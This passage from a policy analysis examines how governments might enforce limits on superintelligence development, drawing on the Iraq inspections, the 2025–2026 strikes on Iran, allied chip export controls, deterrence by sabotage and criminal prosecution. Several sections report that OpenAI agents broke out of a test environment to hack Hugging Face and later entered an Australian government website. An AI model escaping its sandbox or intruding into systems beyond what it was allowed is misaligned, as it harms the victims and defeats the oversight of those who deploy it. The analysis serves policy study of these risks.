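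Moving decisions out of the Security Council does not by itself stop one state from blocking them. Wasil and colleagues also studied the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and technology exports whose members decide everything by consensus. Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's lists of controlled goods, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. The Executive Council in the AI draft would also decide by consensus, but with fewer members. Agreement would be easier to reach, but any veto would be more likely to come from an interested party.

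Other proposals would penalise violators by restricting their computing power. Under *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an international body would hear serious cases and could prompt governments to impose export controls and cut the violator off from shared computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that need a licence to operate and shut themselves down when they exceed a computing limit. Scher and his co-authors mention a similar option, in which several governments would have to keep approving a chip's licence.

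Such licences would work like snapback, because a violator's protector could not veto the penalty, and enforcement would not require bombing. For the 29-day run, a weekly licence would allow a much faster response than any negotiation.

Each licensing government could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its forbidden projects. The United States used its power to hold contracts under oil-for-food so freely that it delayed child vaccines. A host state would expect similar treatment and try to make its own unlocked chips. The method also could not reach the millions of chips already in use unless governments first found and refitted them.

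### Would informed rivals need enforcement?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the debate about penalties may be largely unnecessary. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, namely that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. On those assumptions, they argue, a race invites attack from rivals, makes loss of control more likely, and concentrates power dangerously even in the winning country. A well-informed government would therefore prefer that nobody raced.

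They describe this as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above 1/9. Inspections would only have to make cheating fairly unlikely, and the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

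The result depends on how much a state values being the only one to race. If it valued that at 12 instead of 2, it would do better to race whatever it believed about the other side. A government that trusted its own engineers to control a superintelligence might well value it that highly. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government might also build the technology because it fears a rival will. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, so it goes ahead.

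Iraq is a warning against assuming that governments are well informed. Saddam had given up his weapons and thought that the CIA knew it, while Washington took his behaviour as proof that he was hiding them. Twelve years of resolutions and several hundred inspections did not produce the modest trust that cooperation requires. Limits on superintelligence might be easier to verify, as Katzke and Futerman argue, because it would need huge data centres visible from space and would not yet be part of the civilian economy. But their argument mainly concerns the United States and China. A company convinced that its own project was safe, or a small state with little to lose, would need other reasons to stop.

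### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists expect rival states to restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state would not try to dominate the others with superintelligence because it would expect them to sabotage its project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with bombs. The paper describes MAIM as a situation that may arise, as nuclear deterrence did, and does not call for attacks on data centres.

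No council would have to find a breach, so the 29-day run would be less of a problem, but the threat has to be believable. Peter Barnett and Scher, who also helped write the draft agreement, had examined this option in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They concluded that governments would need clear red lines that they could monitor, the ability to disrupt a project, and the will to do it. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for foreign intelligence services to see inside and interfere. It is hard to imagine a company or its government aiming for that. Barnett and Scher also ask whether repeated sabotage would work and whether governments would develop the methods in time.

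*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related worry that if developers made their systems very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

Article XII is closer to this idea than its legal language suggests. The proposal describes deterrence as central to the agreement and puts the threat in writing so that nobody will misjudge it. The treaty adds a shared definition of the red line, limits on the attacker's aims and a promise not to retaliate. Iraq's record gives some support for putting the red line in writing. The Security Council threatened "severest consequences" and "serious consequences" without defining the offence or the response, and Iraq repeatedly tested how far it could go. Iraq gave way in November 1998 when it knew that bombers were about to attack, but its cooperation deteriorated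 within weeks.

### Prosecuting people

Force and sanctions mostly fall on states, although a private company may have committed the offence. Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that treaty designers should also study the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. The court acts only when national courts cannot or will not, and its members promise to help it gather evidence and make arrests. Pearce thinks an AI treaty could borrow both rules, because the data centre, the researchers and the company's owners might be in different countries. He also wants international oversight to stop a company from breaking the rules in one country and profiting from the result in another.

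Pearce doubts that governments would give an international criminal court power over AI development, and he notes that the existing court cannot try companies. He suggests penalties like those in the European Union's AI Act, under which a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. A company that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might risk even a fine of that size. The drafters estimate that a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, and the threat of prison might matter more to them. Under the draft, each party would punish forbidden research in its own courts, and a footnote suggests that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

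The Security Council took a small step in this direction in 1997, when it banned travel by Iraqi officials who had obstructed inspectors. Iraq obstructed them again the following year, though a travel ban is a much lighter penalty than prison.

Prosecution could also make it harder to learn what had happened. Inspectors in Iraq depended on scientists and officials who had taken part in the forbidden work and so had good reason to keep quiet. An engineer who faced life in prison for helping to train a model would have the same reason. The draft tries to avoid this by protecting whistleblowers from prosecution and offering them and their families asylum. Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 revealed more about Iraq's weapons programs than four years of inspections had. He returned to Iraq the following February after Saddam promised to pardon him, and was killed within days.

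## Whether governments would jointly act against a defiant AI developer

A coalition can punish a defiant developer only if enough governments want limits on AI and agree on what those limits are. By December 2026 the United States and China, which host the leading developers, had begun regular talks on the risks of AI, but neither had accepted a limit that another government could enforce.

### The Security Council session of September 2026

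France held the Security Council's presidency in September and called a ministerial briefing on AI for the 23rd. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. But the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the September briefing as the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a loss of human control. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website.

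France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit. A government that wanted the Council to declare an AI project a threat to the peace would probably start with the same argument. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted common rules written within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, was less specific. He said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

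The United States opposed any global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that governments should regulate for their own people (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He wanted the Council only to share best practices (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The day before, President Donald Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

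China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. But he also attacked powers that protect their technological lead through monopoly "in their quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He was apparently referring to the United States, whose controls on chip exports are the first measure a Western coalition would use against a developer. China's support for stronger rules therefore does not imply support for enforcing them through export controls.

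Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) that the Russian mission had warned that Western states had the upper hand in the Council and might impose their own self-interested approach to AI. Russia could veto any measure it saw as such an imposition, including one against a developer in another country.

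Outside the Western AI powers and China, many governments worried about exclusion as well as danger. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention. At a later Council debate that Latvia organized in November, India's ambassador said that the use of new technology in conflicts should respect states' sovereignty, according to Amar Ujala's *संयुक्त राष्ट्र* (2026).

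In 2002 all fifteen Council members wanted Iraq disarmed but disagreed about how to do it. They have no such shared goal on AI, because the United States, the most powerful member, does not accept that there is much to enforce. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) notes that Trump has called the risks of AI a "hoax".

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

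American policy was softer in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had just held their first dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington that week. The two governments then announced that they would continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

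The channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington could use it to say that this was not an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would staff each end. The channel would give each government earlier notice of the other's accidents, but no right to inspect or stop anything.

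Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China said Xi also told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

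On 20 November Trump went further, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but adds that Trump gave no details. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had said before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

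This is a real change since September, but it is still only a promise to negotiate. In Iraq, the Security Council had a written list of banned weapons and an accepted deadline before it argued about enforcement.

### The allied controls on chips

Governments have already acted together, without the Security Council, to restrict AI development in another country. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands control exports to China of the machines that make advanced chips, and the United States also controls exports of the chips themselves.

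In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, including those made abroad with American technology, and of American chipmaking machines. But American makers of these machines risked losing Chinese customers to competitors such as Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text. Japan and the Netherlands then wrote their own rules, which did not name China. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon.

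Only three governments had to agree, and the Dutch had been withholding ASML's best machines since 2019 at American urging. Japan and the Netherlands also knew that Washington could try to apply its own rules to their companies, because many of the companies' machines contain American parts. By cooperating, they kept control of the licences. In the 1990 bargaining, Council members similarly expected the United States to act anyway, and by agreeing they got more limited action.

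The arrangement began to weaken almost at once. Chinese companies stocked up before the rules took effect and exploited gaps in them, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Washington then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop servicing machines already in China. Japanese officials feared that China would retaliate by cutting off minerals that Japanese carmakers need. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries, which kept the group together but left the rules uneven.

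In October 2025, China showed what retaliation could look like. After the Dutch government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports of the company's finished chips. European carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

Washington also weakened its side of the bargain. In August 2025 it let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell a less powerful chip in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. Taking a share of the revenue from these sales makes it hard for Washington to ask allies to give up their own sales for the sake of security.

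In November 2026 the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, but Bessent said few Chinese companies were ordering it as they tried to build their own supply. The Treasury and Commerce departments disagreed in public about how strict to be. On 16 November the United States tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres. It now requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was due to expire that month.

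The export controls on China show that allies can coordinate coercion without a treaty or a Council vote. They are weaker evidence that allies would punish a developer for breaking a rule, because they were meant to keep a rival behind. China had broken no agreed limit on AI, and no Chinese action would clearly end the controls. The Iraq embargo had a similar defect once American officials said they would not lift it while Saddam was in power. The coalition has also already carried out its best threat. China has gone without the most advanced chips since 2022, so denying them would add little penalty if a Chinese developer later crossed an agreed line. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of chipmaking machine, although it had not yet made working chips.

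### The strikes on Iran and how allies reacted

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board of 35 governments voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had breached its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American forces struck three nuclear sites. Neither government had Security Council authorization. Israel said it was defending itself, and the United States told the Council it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel.

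The board had not found that Iran was building a bomb, and the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Brundage, writing while Iran was under attack, calls this a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure large-scale enrichment fairly well, and few people doubted their main conclusions, but they could not easily tell whether Iran had decided to make a weapon. American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about whether it had.

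Allied governments mostly avoided the legal question, and none punished Israel or the United States. Japan's foreign minister strongly condemned Israel's first strikes, but three days later Japan joined the rest of the G7 in affirming Israel's right to defend itself. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. Britain took no part, and its foreign secretary declined to say whether the American strikes were lawful. President Emmanuel Macron said they had no legal basis, although France shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb.

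Two months later Britain, France and Germany, which had been unwilling to bomb Iran themselves, used snapback, a lawful penalty, to restore the UN sanctions. Meanwhile Iran had stopped most inspections, so the IAEA could no longer track the enriched uranium that the strikes were supposed to deal with.

The strikes did not settle the matter, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day and urged Iranians to take over their government. Britain at first refused to let American forces use its bases, then allowed limited strikes on Iranian missile sites. Spain refused outright, and Trump threatened to cut off trade with it. Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which hurt countries that had not been consulted about the war. The main fighting stopped with a ceasefire in April.

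The two attacks are good evidence that some states now enforce limits on weapons without a mandate, and that their allies will tolerate a short operation they would not have approved. The allies became less tolerant when the attackers widened their aim. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither Russia nor China was prepared to fight for it, so the attacks offer little evidence of what would happen if a government bombed a Chinese or American data centre.

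### Four possible host states

The table shows how the answer depends on the developer's location. "Allied state" means an ally of the United States, and "third state" means a country that is neither a US ally nor a permanent member of the Security Council.

| Host state | Who could veto | Who has leverage | What needs no Council mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The United States | Its own government; the EU through its market; chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | American law enforcement; foreign fines and bans on sales; export refusals |
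| China | China, and probably Russia | Its own government; the United States and its allies through chips and tools | Chip, tool and cloud controls; bans on sales; blacklists |
| Allied state | The United States, and the host if it is Britain or France | The United States through chips, cloud services and military protection; the EU over its members | Private pressure; licence refusals; cloud cut-offs |
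| Third state | Any permanent member willing to protect it | The United States through chips and cloud services; China as another supplier | National sanctions; licence refusals; cloud cut-offs |

Force is missing from the last column because, without the Council's authorisation, it would require either the host state's consent or a claim of self-defence that most governments would dispute.

Foreign governments can do little to an American developer if Washington protects it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the company would lose only its European sales and could go on training models in the United States. The Dutch company ASML could refuse to service chipmaking machines, but it depends on American parts, including a light source made in California. Taiwan and Japan, which also supply the chip industry,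 depend on American military protection. China could withhold rare earths, as it has done successfully in trade disputes, but few would trust that it was doing so for the sake of safety.

Enforcement therefore depends on the American government. In late September Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a pledge to strengthen their internal oversight. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These promises do not limit what the companies may build. Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, more of the world's computing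 power will be in the United States, which can police it directly and can veto Security Council action against it.

China already regulates its AI companies and could shut down a private one that defied it. A project that the Chinese government wants would be harder to stop, because China could veto any Security Council resolution and an attack would risk war between nuclear powers. That leaves economic pressure, most of which the United States is already applying.

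China has also been making that pressure harder to apply. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes an American warning that new Chinese regulations could let Beijing seize the assets of companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls. A European or Japanese company with factories in China might be punished whichever government it obeyed. Other governments would also have to believe the accusation. Bessent has said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so a finding of breach from his government would look like an attempt to protect that lead.

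If the developer were in a state allied with the United States, the Security Council would hardly matter, because Washington would prefer to settle things privately and usually could. It has done this with nuclear weapons. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea to give up a French plant for extracting plutonium, and in 1988 it made Taiwan close a research reactor after a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA defected. Both governments relied on the United States for their defence. A veto would not necessarily protect an ally. Britain and France vetoed a ceasefire resolution during their attack on Egypt in 1956, but the United States refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw.

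An allied government might not control the developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and much of its computing power is elsewhere. Britain could raid the offices, but only the company or Washington could cut off all the servers. An ally that wanted the United States to act against an American developer would have little leverage. Australia found that it could draw publicity to an intrusion by an OpenAI agent, but it has no obvious way to compel the company to change.

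Joint action is most likely against a developer in a third state, the case closest to Iraq. A country with no veto and no chip industry would need foreign hardware to train an advanced model, and the November rule already lets Washington refuse it. Cutting off cloud services would be even faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU put sanctions on it, and restored them only after Nayara went to court. India had not agreed to those sanctions, and the Council had not imposed them.

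A patron of the target could still block the Council. Russia and China ended the UN's expert monitoring of Iran in September, and China could sell its own chips to a country the United States had cut off. Governments that already complain of gatekeeping would notice that the American rule burdens Malaysia and Brazil but exempts American companies operating there. They might quietly help the target, as Iraq's neighbours helped Iraq by buying its oil.

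### How well the Iraq case transfers

People who think Iraq is a useful model can point to the conditions under which governments did act together. Governments agreed to act most easily when they shared a view of what Iraq had done, as they did after its visible occupation of Kuwait in 1990 and after the Council's statements before the strikes of January 1993. They trusted inspectors more when the inspectors did not work for an interested government. They supported a war to free Kuwait but not one that would end in an occupation of unknown length.

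Each condition has a possible equivalent for AI. The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025, and in September 2026 the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Governments therefore had an account that did not come from the US government, the Chinese government or OpenAI. But the panel has no power to inspect, and nobody has agreed that its findings would trigger any action.

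Inspection might be easier than in Iraq. Brundage thinks inspectors could follow chips more easily than nuclear technology, because so few companies make them. He expects they could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find it much harder to track the top thousand. He also doubts they could easily tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature. A limited aim is the easiest of the three to copy, at least in principle. A coalition could demand that a developer stop one training run or surrender one cluster, and promise in writing to lift its measures once the developer had done so.

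Brundage points out that there is also some common ground on the danger. In the Council, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for agreements to build on it, with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common tests and a way to report serious incidents. Iraq's case suggests caution about how much this common ground is worth, because governments that agreed Saddam must disarm did not agree on what to do when he seemed not to have done so.

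The first argument against applying the Iraq model to AI is that hospitals, banks and schools already run on the same chips, and often the same models, as a dangerous project. A cut-off would hurt all of them, and governments that remember the argument over Iraq's child mortality would hesitate to impose one. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, so countries asked to enforce a limit may feel that they are giving up growth because of a problem created elsewhere. Even victims of an attack may depend on the models that a coalition wants to restrict. Clément Delangue, who co-founded Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had too many restrictions.

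Inspections are also less likely to settle disagreement about the threat from AI than they were over Iraq. In 2003 governments disagreed about whether Iraq had hidden weapons, which a thorough enough search could eventually establish. With AI, inspectors might have access to the model, its training records and its engineers and still disagree about what the model would do. A government that thought the risk was exaggerated could therefore still think so after a complete inspection.

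No permanent member of the Security Council was willing to protect Iraq in 1990, but the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which can both veto Council action. This rules out a Council mandate against a developer in either country unless that country asks for help. The veto is a smaller obstacle to economic measures, which do not need the Council, and smaller still when the developer is in a third state. The most realistic form of joint action may be an agreement between Washington and Beijing that both impose on their own companies and on everyone else. The Council could give it legal force if Russia, Britain and France did not veto it, though much of the world would regard it as a cartel.

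The dispute about the threat could end faster than the others. The occupation of Kuwait convinced governments in four days, and an AI accident that killed many people might have a similar effect, even on an American president who doubts the risk. The Hugging Face attack and the intrusion in Australia killed nobody, but they came shortly before Washington agreed to an incident channel that it might otherwise have thought unnecessary. Governments that decide after a disaster are not always careful about evidence, however. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration invaded Iraq, which had nothing to do with them.
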